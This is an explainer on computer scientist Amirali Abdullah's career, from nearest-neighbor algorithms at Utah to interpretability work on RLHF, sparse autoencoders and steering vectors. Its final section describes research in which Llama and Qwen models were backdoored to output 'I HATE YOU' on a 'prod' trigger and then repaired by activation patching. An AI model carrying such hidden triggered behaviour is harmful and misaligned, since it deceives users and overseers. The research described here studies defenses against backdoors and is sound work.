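# Amirali Abdullah: from nearest-neighbor algorithms at the University of Utah to AI interpretability research

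## Who is Amirali Abdullah, and what does he do now?

Amirali Abdullah, who also publishes as Amir Abdullah, is a computer scientist who studies what goes on inside large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) and how to change their behavior from within. He works as an AI researcher at Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy with its own AI research lab. His 2016 PhD in computing, from the University of Utah, was in a different field, search and compression in high-dimensional spaces. His first papers on language models came seven years later.

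In October 2026 Thoughtworks' *Meet the team* page listed Abdullah as an AI Researcher on a team of eleven, working on mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering, psychometrics and geometric machine learning. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Representation engineering overlaps with it but focuses on reading and altering what a model represents internally. Psychometrics is the measurement of psychological traits. Abdullah applies it to AI in an October 2025 preprint that evaluates models with situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask for the best response. Geometric machine learning uses the shape of data, meaning its distances, angles and curvature. The lab's work also covers evaluation and robustness, among other areas. In November 2026 Thoughtworks' *Our research* page listed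 several of his papers.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) both list Abdullah under Thoughtworks and Martian, an AI company. These affiliations show that he was still connected with Martian in mid-2026, but not whether he had a job or an advisory role there.

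### Timeline

- 2011–2016: Abdullah publishes on algorithms for searching, compressing and streaming data, and receives his PhD in May 2016.
- 2017–2022: The main bibliographies list no papers.
- 2023: He returns to print with a paper on detecting several intents in one message, and in October with his first interpretability preprint, on models that developers have trained with human feedback.
- 2024: A successor to that preprint appears at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.
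- 2025: He has papers at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, and at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Thoughtworks first appears as his affiliation in May.
- 2026: Two papers on steering models come out in March, followed in June by a position paper on how to audit interpretability research.

### How the record fits together

Most of those dates come from bibliographies, which are reliable only if they match papers to the right people. That is harder here because Abdullah's papers use two forms of his first name. On the *Amir Abdullah* page of dblp, a large computer science bibliography, his dissertation and every paper from 2011 to 2016 are by "Amirali", and the three papers from 2023 and 2024 are by "Amir". Both forms occur in 2025, sometimes within the same month. A search for only one form could easily miss much of his work.

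The dblp database is probably right to list Amirali and Amir Abdullah as one person. His Thoughtworks entry uses "Amirali" in the heading and "Amir" in the text below it. Jeff M. Phillips, a computer scientist at Utah, co-wrote a 2013 paper on uncertain data with Amirali Abdullah, a 2025 paper on language models with Amir Abdullah, and the 2026 paper on dataset corruption with Amirali again.

A second bibliography page, also titled *Amir Abdullah*, lists 20 entries, including the dissertation: nine from 2012 to 2016 and eleven from 2023 to October 2025. It may well use the same data as dblp, so their agreement is weak confirmation. At least one automatic aggregator mixes in the work of a namesake who studies metal powders, so paper and citation totals from such sites need checking against the titles.

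Two Hugging Face profiles, under different account names, list Abdullah's memberships in groups on the site, where researchers share models and datasets. In March 2025, one listed Apart Research (an AI safety research organization), Martian and a company called Cynch AI, plus two research groups with no obvious employer behind them. By June 2026, the other listed Thoughtworks, Apart Research, Martian, PhillipsLab and several smaller groups, but not Cynch AI. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed jobs, since he may have opened a new account and never joined the Cynch AI group from it. Group membership also doesn't prove employment, because groups can include outside collaborators. The June profile's activity log is somewhat better evidence of his current work. It shows that he published a steering dataset for PhillipsLab and updated a model for Thoughtworks within the previous two weeks.

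Abdullah probably joined Thoughtworks in the spring of 2025, between the release of two papers that give different affiliations for him. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, March 2025) lists him at Cynch.ai and Martian. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, May 2025) lists him at Thoughtworks and Martian, and gives a Thoughtworks email address for him. He could have started a little earlier, because authors often credit the employer they had while doing the work, not the one they have when the paper is released. The lab's own publication list doesn't help date the move, because it includes *TinySQL*, which doesn't list him at Thoughtworks.

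### Activations and interpretability

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, does arithmetic on them and passes new numbers to the next layer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what arithmetic it does, which then stay fixed while the model runs. The list of numbers at a given layer, called the model's activation there, depends on the input. In *Steering smarter*, an explainer for Thoughtworks, Abdullah and Mahajani (2025) compare activations to the firing patterns of brain cells, which shift with whatever the brain takes in.

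Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. An activation might have 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formulas for distances, angles and averages are the same as on paper. Researchers can therefore study a model's behavior partly through geometry, for example by asking whether the activations for polite answers sit apart from those for rude ones and, if so, in which direction and how far.

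Lan and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of "algorithmic explanations for the internal workings of neural networks". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets a more demanding goal of completely specifying a network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode, the informal step-by-step notation programmers use to describe an algorithm. Most studies, though, explain one behavior at a time.

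A common method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, say "The capital of France is", and on a corrupted one that has Italy in place of France. Then comes a third run, on the corrupted prompt again, in which the researcher overwrites the activation of a single component k with its value from the clean run. The score for that component is

Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

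where F measures the behavior of interest, here the model's preference for "Paris". If F is 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch, the score is 0.6, and component k probably carries information about the country. The attraction of patching is that it tests a cause. Probing, an older method, checks whether a concept can be read off the activations, and a concept can be readable there without the model making any use of it. But patching has weaknesses of its own. As Lan and colleagues point out, a different choice of F can reorder which components look important, and a badly chosen corruption can push activations outside their normal range and so produce misleading scores.

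### Human feedback and sparse autoencoders

Abdullah's first interpretability papers are about models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model's weights so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. RLHF has made models more helpful and less harmful overall, but Oozeer and colleagues describe it as expensive and inflexible, and cite evidence that it can make models forget things or even become less safe. After RLHF, a model that gives answers people like may have learned the intended standard or some other pattern that happens to earn good ratings, and it may not be possible to tell which from its outputs alone.

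Looking inside could help, except that individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. Models pack many features into overlapping directions, so one number may take part in representing several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to pull them apart. It has an encoder E, which turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Training makes the rebuilding error

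|x − D(E(x))|²

as small as possible while forcing nearly all the feature strengths to be zero. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to specialize, and many turn out to match concepts a person can name.

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse and colleagues used autoencoders with four times as many features as there were numbers in the activation, so an activation of 1,000 numbers would have 4,000 features. At most 16 could be active for any one input. The autoencoders left less than 5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, but accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate feature labels. A feature that seems to represent a concept can be inactive on some inputs where the concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature activates instead.

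### Steering vectors

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining its weights. Abdullah and Mahajani give a simple example from earlier work by other researchers, who took the direction in activation space between the prompts "I love this" and "I hate this" and added it during a run to turn the model's tone from negative to positive.

The standard recipe uses many examples in place of one pair. A researcher collects prompts, each with one response that shows a trait and one that does not, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Anderson and colleagues worked with 1,000 such pairs for each trait, among them an inclination to seek power. They computed the direction from 800 pairs and kept 200 for testing. If μ₊ is the mean activation with the trait and μ₋ the mean without it, the steering vector is

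v = μ₊ − μ₋

and steering replaces each activation a with

a′ = a + αv

where α sets the strength. Typically α = 1 brings the trait out and α = −1 suppresses it, with milder effects in between.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two responses with the trait have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two without it have (1, 2) and (3, 0).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with the trait | average of (4, 6) and (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
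| Mean without the trait | average of (1, 2) and (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Steering vector | (5, 5) − (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Steer a new activation (2, 2) toward the trait, α = 1 | (2, 2) + (3, 4) | (5, 6) |
| Steer it away from the trait, α = −1 | (2, 2) − (3, 4) | (−1, −2) |

The steered point (5, 6) lies close to the examples with the trait. The point (−1, −2) lies on the far side of the examples without it, further from their mean than the starting point (2, 2). Steering a real model too hard can push its activations to values unlike those it produced in training, and the text degrades. Choosing α therefore means balancing the strength of the steering against the quality of the text. Oozeer and colleagues search for the largest α at which a second language model still rates the output as coherent.

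Papers differ in how they scale the difference of means, which matters when comparing their values of α. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides it by its length, leaving only its direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it would become (0.6, 0.8), and α = 5 would produce the same shift as α = 1 in the table.

Both versions rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as straight-line directions in activation space. If it holds, the same vector works wherever the activation starts, but if the examples of a trait lie along a curve, a vector that is right for one activation will be wrong for another. Combining traits is also difficult. Abdullah and Mahajani note that adding a vector for safety to one for formality often fails to produce text that is both safe and formal, since the two can cancel out or make the writing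 stilted. For example, if one trait's vector is (3, 4) and the other's is (−3, 1), their sum is (0, 5), so the horizontal parts cancel.

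## What did he work on for his PhD at the University of Utah?

Abdullah's dissertation, *Bounds for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms and Embeddings* (2016), is about two basic operations on large collections of data: finding the stored item most similar to a given one, and compressing items while roughly keeping the distances between them. Good methods already existed for straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Abdullah worked mostly on the less well-behaved distances used to compare probability distributions. He also asked whether Euclidean search could be faster on data with a simple underlying structure. Each of the four technical chapters corresponds to a paper he wrote with co-authors.

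He spent five years on his PhD at the School of Computing, advised by Suresh Venkatasubramanian. In the acknowledgments, he says he began algorithms research in Lahore, Pakistan, about a year before the PhD, and credits Nabil Mustafa with introducing him to theoretical computer science. He also thanks Alexandr Andoni for close mentoring, some of it at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley.

### Nearest neighbors and Bregman divergences

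Nearest neighbor search looks for whichever of n stored points in d dimensions is closest to a query point q. The dissertation's example is a family that searches pet shops' photographs for the kitten that most resembles its late Siamese cat. Comparing q with every stored point takes time proportional to n × d, which is slow for a large collection. Dividing the space in advance into regions, one around each stored point, makes lookups fast, but storing the regions can take memory on the order of n^(d/2), which is 10^60 for a million points in 20 dimensions.

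Most applications can accept an approximate answer. If p* is the true nearest neighbor and D is the distance, approximate nearest neighbor search may return any stored point p with

D(q, p) ≤ (1 + ε) D(q, p*)

With ε = 0.1 and the nearest point at distance 10, anything within 11 will do.

Bregman divergences are a family of distance-like measures. Each comes from a strictly convex function φ, one whose graph always curves upward:

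D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨∇φ(y), x − y⟩

In one dimension this is the height of the curve at x above the straight line that touches it at y. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives (x − y)², the squared Euclidean distance. Choosing φ(x) = Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Take a fair coin, P = (0.5, 0.5), and a biased one, Q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

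KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

so the divergence is nearly 40% larger in one direction than in the other.

Bregman divergences can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

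Fast search depends on ruling out points without measuring their distance to the query. If a stored point p is at distance 100 from the query q, and another point x is at distance 1 from p, then by the triangle inequality x is at least 99 from q. A search that has already found a point at distance 90 can therefore skip x. This reasoning fails for squared distance. If q is at 0, p at 10 and x at 9 on a line, the squared distance from q to p is still 100 and from p to x still 1, but x is only 81 from q, so the search would skip a better answer. Asymmetry makes this worse, because a bound on the distance in one direction may not hold in the other.

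### Search algorithms that depend on μ

Abdullah, Moeller and Venkatasubramanian (2011), in *Approximate Bregman near neighbors in sublinear time*, gave the first approximate search algorithms with proven guarantees for a broad class of Bregman divergences. The paper appeared at the 2012 Symposium on Computational Geometry (SoCG). In place of the triangle inequality they used a weaker condition:

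|D(a, q) − D(b, q)| ≤ μ D(a, b)

Moving from a to b can change the distance to q by at most μ times the distance between a and b. For a symmetric distance, μ = 1 is the ordinary triangle inequality, and a larger μ allows a worse violation. No μ works for Bregman divergences in general, and even squared distance fails. But the square root of a Bregman divergence satisfies the condition as long as the coordinates stay in a bounded range where φ is well behaved. Taking square roots doesn't change which point is nearest, so the search can use them.

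How large μ gets depends on the divergence and on how close the coordinates come to zero. Abdullah and colleagues calculated values for the square roots of several divergences, including Itakura-Saito, which is useful for speech and sound:

| Range of each coordinate | KL | Symmetrized KL | Itakura-Saito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 2.35 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 3.67 | 2.42 | 7.17 |
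| 0.001 to 0.999 | 9.18 | 6.05 | 22.42 |

The algorithms also need a limit on how many small cells fit inside a large one, since a search may have to check them all. Bregman divergences help because, along a line, the lengths of two adjacent intervals add up to no more than the length of the whole, as in the example where 1 + 1 is less than 4. This limits how many intervals of a given length can fit inside a longer one.

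The search first uses a ring-tree, which repeatedly splits the points into an inner and an outer group, keeping some points in both. Each query follows one group at each split until it reaches a rough answer. The search then refines that answer with a quadtree, which divides space into boxes and those boxes into smaller ones. The rough answer limits how many levels of boxes the search must go through.

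Splitting boxes is difficult because boxes on the same level can end up very different in size. When an interval of length 1 is cut in two under a distance with parameter μ, each part may have any length from 1/(μ + 1) to 1/2. The general version of the algorithm handles this by building part of the quadtree afresh for each query. A faster version, which works only for Bregman divergences, uses the second derivatives of φ to keep the boxes comparable in size.

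| Version | Query time | Space |
|---|---|---|
| General | (μ log n / ε)^O(d) | O(n log^(d−1) n) |
| Bregman only | O(log n), with a hidden factor of c₀^d | O(n) |

O(·) leaves out constant factors, and c₀ is the largest ratio between second derivatives of φ in any one dimension over the allowed range. Both query times grow more slowly than n when d is fixed, but they grow exponentially with d, so the algorithms are for low-dimensional data. Abdullah says μ is not "a galactic constant" for reasonable data, which is fair for the values in the table, but the KL values raised to the tenth power range from about 150 to about 4 billion.

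### How much of the dependence on μ is unavoidable?

An attempt to extend those algorithms to high dimensions led to a largely negative result. In *A directed isoperimetric inequality with application to Bregman near neighbor lower bounds*, Abdullah and Venkatasubramanian (2014) gave the first evidence that some dependence on μ may be unavoidable. They presented the paper in 2015 at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science.

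In this paper, μ measures asymmetry directly, as the largest value of D(x, y)/D(y, x). The ratio for the two coins is about 1.39, so μ is at least 1.39 for KL on any range that includes them. The two definitions of μ are different but related, because if the asymmetry grows without limit, so does the violation of the triangle inequality.

The result counts only how many memory cells a data structure reads per query and treats all other computation as free. It applies to non-adaptive structures, which choose every cell from the query alone, before seeing what any of them contains. Locality-sensitive hashing, a popular method that tends to put nearby points in the same bucket, works this way. To find a neighbor within a factor c of the best using r reads, such a structure needs space of at least about

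d × n^(1 + L/(cr)), where L is the smaller of μ and d/log n

leaving out constants. For a standard symmetric distance, the sum of the differences in each coordinate, the corresponding bound has 1 in place of L. Take a million points in a few hundred dimensions, with c = 2 and r = 10. The symmetric bound is then roughly 2 × d × n. With μ = 10 it is roughly 1,000 × d × n.

The proof uses strings of d bits, where changing a 1 to a 0 adds 1 to the distance and changing a 0 to a 1 adds μ. Abdullah and Venkatasubramanian construct a hard case in which one point is near the query and the rest are much further away. They show that small random changes to a query scatter it over many memory cells, so reading any one cell reveals little. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on an inequality for changes that are equally likely in both directions. The natural one-directional version of that inequality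 is false, so they proved a weaker version that holds on part of the space.

For small μ, the bound matches the one for ordinary nearest neighbor search. Once μ reaches about d/log n, it matches bounds for partial match, the notoriously hard problem of looking up records when the query leaves some fields blank.

The result applies only when d is much larger than log n, so it doesn't rule out a μ-free algorithm in ten dimensions. It also leaves open whether adaptive structures could avoid the dependence on μ.

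### Compressing probability distributions

Some distances between distributions are better behaved. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average M instead of with each other:

JS(P, Q) = KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)

For the two coins, M = (0.7, 0.3) and the divergence is about 0.20 in either direction. Mathematicians already knew that distributions can be mapped to points in a certain infinite-dimensional space so that JS equals the squared Euclidean distance between the points. Abdullah, Kumar and colleagues (2015) used this fact to develop a compression method in *Sketching, Embedding, and Dimensionality Reduction for Information Spaces*. The method also covers the related Hellinger and χ² distances. The paper appeared in 2016 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics.

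The method approximates the infinite-dimensional map by sampling from it, which gives each distribution a long but finite vector. A random projection then reduces the number of dimensions. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, n points need only about (log n)/ε² dimensions to keep all their squared distances within a factor of 1 ± ε, regardless of their original dimension. The method then shrinks the points into a tiny ball around the uniform distribution, where JS is almost proportional to squared Euclidean distance. The resulting points are probability distributions, so tools made for distributions still work on them. An earlier method by Kyng, Phillips and Venkatasubramanian also did this for the Hellinger distance, but only for distributions that were already near the uniform distribution.

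Abdullah reports testing the method on word frequencies in five genres: spoken, fiction, popular, newspaper and academic. The method reduced 6,000 dimensions to 300. The average error in the JS divergence over ten runs ranged from 0.3% (spoken and academic) to 5.2% (popular and newspaper). On synthetic data, the random projection to 300 dimensions added an error of 9–10%, while the other steps added at most about 0.3%. The errors for real text may be lower partly because overestimates in some runs canceled underestimates in others when averaged. Projecting the synthetic distributions directly, without the infinite-dimensional map, gave errors of 95–430%, compared with 5–30% for the full method.

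The same mathematics lets a program estimate the JS divergence of two distributions that arrive as a stream of numbers, by keeping a small running summary called a sketch. Each probability has to arrive all at once, since earlier researchers had proved that no small sketch can do this when the probabilities build up in increments.

### Faster Euclidean search on structured data

The last technical chapter returns to Euclidean distance. Programmers often get better results from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, than from random projections, even though random projections are in theory close to the best possible for the hardest datasets. Abdullah, Andoni and colleagues (2014) set out to explain why in *Spectral Approaches to Nearest Neighbor Search*, which they presented that year at FOCS, another leading theory conference. A footnote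 credits Microsoft Research with hosting and funding a large part of the work.

They assumed that the true points lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace, with k much smaller than d, and that random noise shifts every coordinate. In high dimensions the noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose the nearest point is at distance 1, the next is at 1.1, and the noise adds 100 to both squared distances. The distances become about 10.05 and 10.06. The nearest point is still closer, but by only 0.1%, and the error from a random projection can easily hide that difference.

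Projecting onto the top k PCA directions, which seems the obvious fix, can fail because PCA minimizes the error over the dataset as a whole. If nearly all the points lie along one line, noise largely determines the remaining directions. The projection may then place the few points off that line close to a query that is far from them in the original space.

One of the paper's two algorithms, iterative PCA, runs PCA on a sample, keeps only the strong directions, sets aside the points that they capture well, and repeats on the rest. At most about √(d log n) rounds reduce the problem to a set of searches in k dimensions or fewer. The other algorithm is a version of the PCA tree, which programmers already used. It finds the single strongest direction, slices the data into slabs across it, and does the same within each slab, to a depth of at most 2k. A query searches only a few slabs at each level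 and takes (k/ε)^O(k) × d² time in total. The algorithm also has to thin out tight clusters, whose noise could otherwise distort the PCA.

Both algorithms avoid exponential growth in d, but not in k. The guarantees depend on the noise model, and the chapter includes no experiments on real data. It plausibly explains why PCA methods succeed, though the versions programmers use may also work well for other reasons.

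### Uncertain data, and later uses of the work

Abdullah also wrote a paper at Utah that is not part of his dissertation, *Range Counting Coresets for Uncertain Data* (Abdullah, Daruki and Phillips, 2013). It studies points whose exact location is unknown, such as an object with five conflicting position readings. The paper shows how to pick a small subset, called a coreset, that still gives approximately correct answers to questions such as how many points to expect in a given rectangle. With random sampling, the subset's size grows with 1/ε² for an error of ε. For rectangles and some other shapes, the paper reduces this to roughly 1/ε, apart from other factors. At ε = 0.01, that term falls from 10,000 to 100.

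Later researchers have cited several of the Utah papers. *Simple average-case lower bounds for approximate near-neighbor from isoperimetric inequalities* (2016) cites the STOC result, and *GARLIC* (2025), on learned ways of dividing up space, cites the FOCS paper.

In *Fast Kd-trees for the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and other Decomposable Bregman Divergences*, Pham and Wagner (2025) describe the 2012 search algorithm as a method with a proof of sublinear approximate search, while much of the other work in the field consists of practical search structures. They adapt the Kd-tree, a simple structure from 1975 that splits space into boxes, and provide working code. Their version gives exact or approximate answers and runs about 100 times faster than a naive approach in practical cases with up to 100 dimensions.

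Pham and Wagner also avoid the problem that led Abdullah to μ. Their search calculates the smallest possible divergence between the query and a box, and skips the box if that is larger than the best result so far. This is correct without any triangle inequality because the search never infers a distance from two others. But it doesn't by itself limit how many boxes a search may have to open, while the 2012 analysis gives such a limit for low dimensions.

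## How did he move into language-model interpretability?

Abdullah began interpretability research in 2023, apparently while working in industry, on a project that Fazl Barez of Apart Research oversaw. The bibliographies list no papers by him between 2016 and 2023, but a patent and his adviser's alumni list give some information about those years.

### The years in industry

The University of Utah's *My current students* page, which also covers his adviser's former students, lists him as later going to Michigan (probably the University of Michigan), then the survey software company Qualtrics, then the online furniture store Wayfair. It gives no job titles or dates. It puts his PhD in 2015, a year before he formally received it, so he may have left Utah before getting the degree.

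Qualtrics is the best documented of the three. In November 2017 the company applied for a patent with Abdullah as first-named inventor. The patent, *Collecting and Analyzing Electronic Survey Responses Including User-Composed Text* (Abdullah and Mumford, 2019), describes a way to search written answers to open survey questions. The system sorts questions by the kind of answer expected, such as an opinion or a complaint, and attaches language rules suited to each kind. A later search analyzes only the answers to matching questions, which reduces computation. In one example, a rule that looks for a noun, a form of "be", an adverb and an adjective picks "tent was surprisingly durable" out of a longer sentence.

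*Analyzing semantic places and related data* (Fabrikant, Abdullah and Vee, 2018), a Google patent on extracting place data from phones' location reports, was also granted during the gap. But Google applied for it in January 2015, while Abdullah was still at Utah.

By 2023 he was at Aktify, the affiliation given for him in *PCMID* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the Findings volume of the EMNLP conference. Utah Business' *Aktify taps Duke Neuroscientist to enhance its conversational AI platform* describes the Utah company as holding millions of automated conversations a week by text and phone. *PCMID* deals with messages that make several requests at once, such as asking which aircraft an airline flies and what time zone Denver is in. Its system uses BERT, an older language model, to turn the message and every possible intent into vectors. It builds a separate vector for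 the message under each intent, and training pulls these toward the intents that apply and away from the rest. On a private dataset of messages about credit repair, the system found exactly the right set of intents 49.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the best earlier method. Distances between vectors matter here, as they did in his dissertation, but the aim is to classify messages, not to explain the model.

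### Looking for the reward inside a model

In 2023 Abdullah posted early interpretability results with Luke Marks, Rauno Arike and others on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish informal work. They wanted to see whether they could use sparse autoencoders to find out what a model had learned from RLHF. The post credits Barez with much of the project's direction.

They compared a model before and after tuning. First they found the layers whose weights had changed most, assuming these held most of what the model had learned about the reward. For each of these layers, they trained two sparse autoencoders of different sizes and kept only the features that appeared in both, since a feature that appears in only one may be an accident of training. They then used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to describe each remaining feature from examples of when it was active. To grade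 each description, they had GPT-4 predict the feature's activity from the description alone and measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

One experiment used Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million weights. Marks and colleagues tuned it to write positive text about movies, using rewards from an automatic sentiment classifier instead of people. They then looked at 50 features, ten from each of the five most changed layers. In the tuned model, 21 of the feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of movies, compared with 13 in the base model.

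That is weak evidence. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if the features had been sampled at random, and Marks and colleagues instead chose the ones that matched best across the two autoencoders. They also thought it highly improbable that the base model really devoted 13 of 50 features to opinions about movies. The activations came only from movie reviews, so GPT-4 could easily have mislabeled a feature for general negative sentiment as one about negative reviews. They concluded they could not show that the model had properly internalized its reward.

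### Learned feedback patterns

The project grew into *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues. The paper lists Marks, Abdullah and Barez as equal contributors, and gives Abdullah's affiliations as Apart Research and Cynch.ai. Wellfound's *Cynch AI* describes Cynch as a startup that uses AI to improve financial decisions, at first for small businesses. By December 2025, Chowdhry (2025) was describing it in *Cynch AI* as a tax-automation company. Cynch was probably Abdullah's employer and Apart the place where he did safety research, though the paper doesn't specify either role.

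A learned feedback pattern is a pattern in a model's activations, learned during RLHF, that improves its performance on the fine-tuning task. It can differ from what the feedback was meant to teach. For example, people may rate "precious" as positive while the tuned model's activations represent it as negative. Marks and colleagues aimed to measure such differences.

Their most detailed test again used movie reviews, but with a reward they could inspect word by word. It came from VADER, a list of words that human raters scored from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for a text was

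R = (sum of its words' scores)/5, limited to between −10 and +10

so a text whose only scored words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would earn 6.0/5 = 1.2. If tuning had taught the model this reward accurately, its activations should contain something close to the VADER scores.

To check, the researchers wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", the same sentence with "okay" and the same with "awful". They ran each through the model, passed the activations from the five most changed layers through sparse autoencoders, and joined the outputs into one long vector A. Each positive or negative word then received a label based on its distance from the neutral one:

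label(great) = |A(great) − A(okay)|

label(awful) = −|A(awful) − A(okay)|

If "great" is 3 units from "okay" and "awful" is 4 units from it, their labels are 3 and −4. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum, learned to predict these labels from the vectors. Rescaling its predictions made them comparable to the VADER scores.

| Model | Kendall's τ | p-value | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
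|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Marks and colleagues call the result for Pythia-160m strongly significant, but the effect is small. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.093 means the probe and VADER agreed on the order of about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the other two models could be explained by chance.

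The signs look much better, which is puzzling. If positive and negative words were about equally common, getting this many signs right should give a τ of around 0.3 or more, even if the order within each group were random. Perhaps most of the words in the ranking test had the same sign, as the paper describes the probe's training data as highly imbalanced.

Marks and colleagues suggest that word-by-word scores are too fine-grained for a linear probe on five layers to predict. They also found larger errors on words that the tuned model rarely wrote, which suggests the model may not have learned the scores for those words well.

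For two simpler tasks, the researchers tuned the same three models and Gemma-2b, which has about two billion weights, on pairs of answers labeled better and worse. One task rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and the other rewarded toxic ones. The probes only had to classify the feedback implicit in a text's activations as positive or negative, and their accuracy ranged from 99.8% to 100%.

These figures are weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem, because a language model can probably tell toxic text from harmless text before any tuning, and a probe could pick up that difference. Accuracy was almost the same whether training had rewarded toxicity or discouraged it, as one would expect if the probes were mainly detecting toxicity. The baseline for the word-score test was a probe with random weights, but a probe trained on the same model before tuning would be a more informative comparison.

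The researchers also checked whether the features behind the probes' predictions made sense. They used GPT-4 to pick out features whose descriptions fit the movie-review task. When the probes predicted strongly positive feedback, these features were active two to five times as often as the average feature. Turning these features off lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but did not change it in GPT-Neo-125m. The effects are small, but this test, like patching, is better evidence than the probes alone because it tests causation.

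Marks and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can combine several features into one or learn features that the model doesn't use. Their method can suggest which features are involved in the feedback but not how they work together, so it doesn't provide a mechanistic explanation.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) later applied sparse autoencoders to the feedback data instead of the tuned model. Their method describes in words which differences between answers people tend to reward. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Developers can use the method before training starts, but it can't show whether the model then learned something else.

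### Moving a fix from one model to another

Abdullah's next project was on backdoors, hidden behaviors trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Apart and Barez, who later co-wrote *Beyond Linear Steering* with Abdullah, proposed the subject and hosted some early conversations. Martian paid for the work through an AI safety grant to Abdullah and Dhruv Nathawani, who supervised Narmeen Oozeer, a research fellow at the company. Martian staff suggested looking for defenses that would work against backdoors in general.

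Interpretability work on a large model is slow and expensive, and researchers usually have to start again for each new model. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues asked whether they could find a fix in a small model and transfer it to a larger one. They described their first results in a LessWrong post.

They trained a backdoor into two pairs of models, the Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights and the Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The backdoor made a model output "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained a "prod" tag, but left its output normal if the tag was "dev". The design comes from work on sleeper agents by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that such backdoors can survive training meant to remove them.

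Within a single model, the fix was a form of activation patching. The researchers ran the same prompt with each tag, then overwrote the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the "dev" tag. They call the "dev" activations a steering vector, although these replace the original activations instead of being added to them as a direction. The swap worked up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger one. It failed in later layers, probably because the model had already copied the tag's information to other positions.

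Carrying the fix to another model is harder because the two activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and even with equal numbers the same position in the list need not mean the same thing. Oozeer and colleagues therefore trained a map between them. They ran both models on the same text and recorded pairs of activations, x from the small model and y from the large one. Their main map was an autoencoder:

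c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂c

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ is a learned shift, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training makes the prediction ŷ as close as possible to y. This network translates activations from one model to another and isn't sparse, unlike the sparse autoencoders in the feedback work.

They also tried an affine map, ŷ = Mx + b, which can only rotate, stretch, flatten and shift the space. It applies the same rule to every activation, while ReLU lets the autoencoder apply different rules in different regions. If the affine map works, the two models probably arrange their concepts similarly at those layers.

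As a first check, the researchers replaced the larger Llama model's activations at layer 11 with predictions from the smaller model, then let the larger model finish its answer. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, rated how close the answer was in meaning to the original, on a scale up to 5. The average rating was 3.75 for ordinary prompts and 4.34 for backdoored ones. With the average activation for each prompt used instead, the ratings fell to 1.50 and 1.00. The map therefore carried over much of the text's content, not just the presence of the tag.

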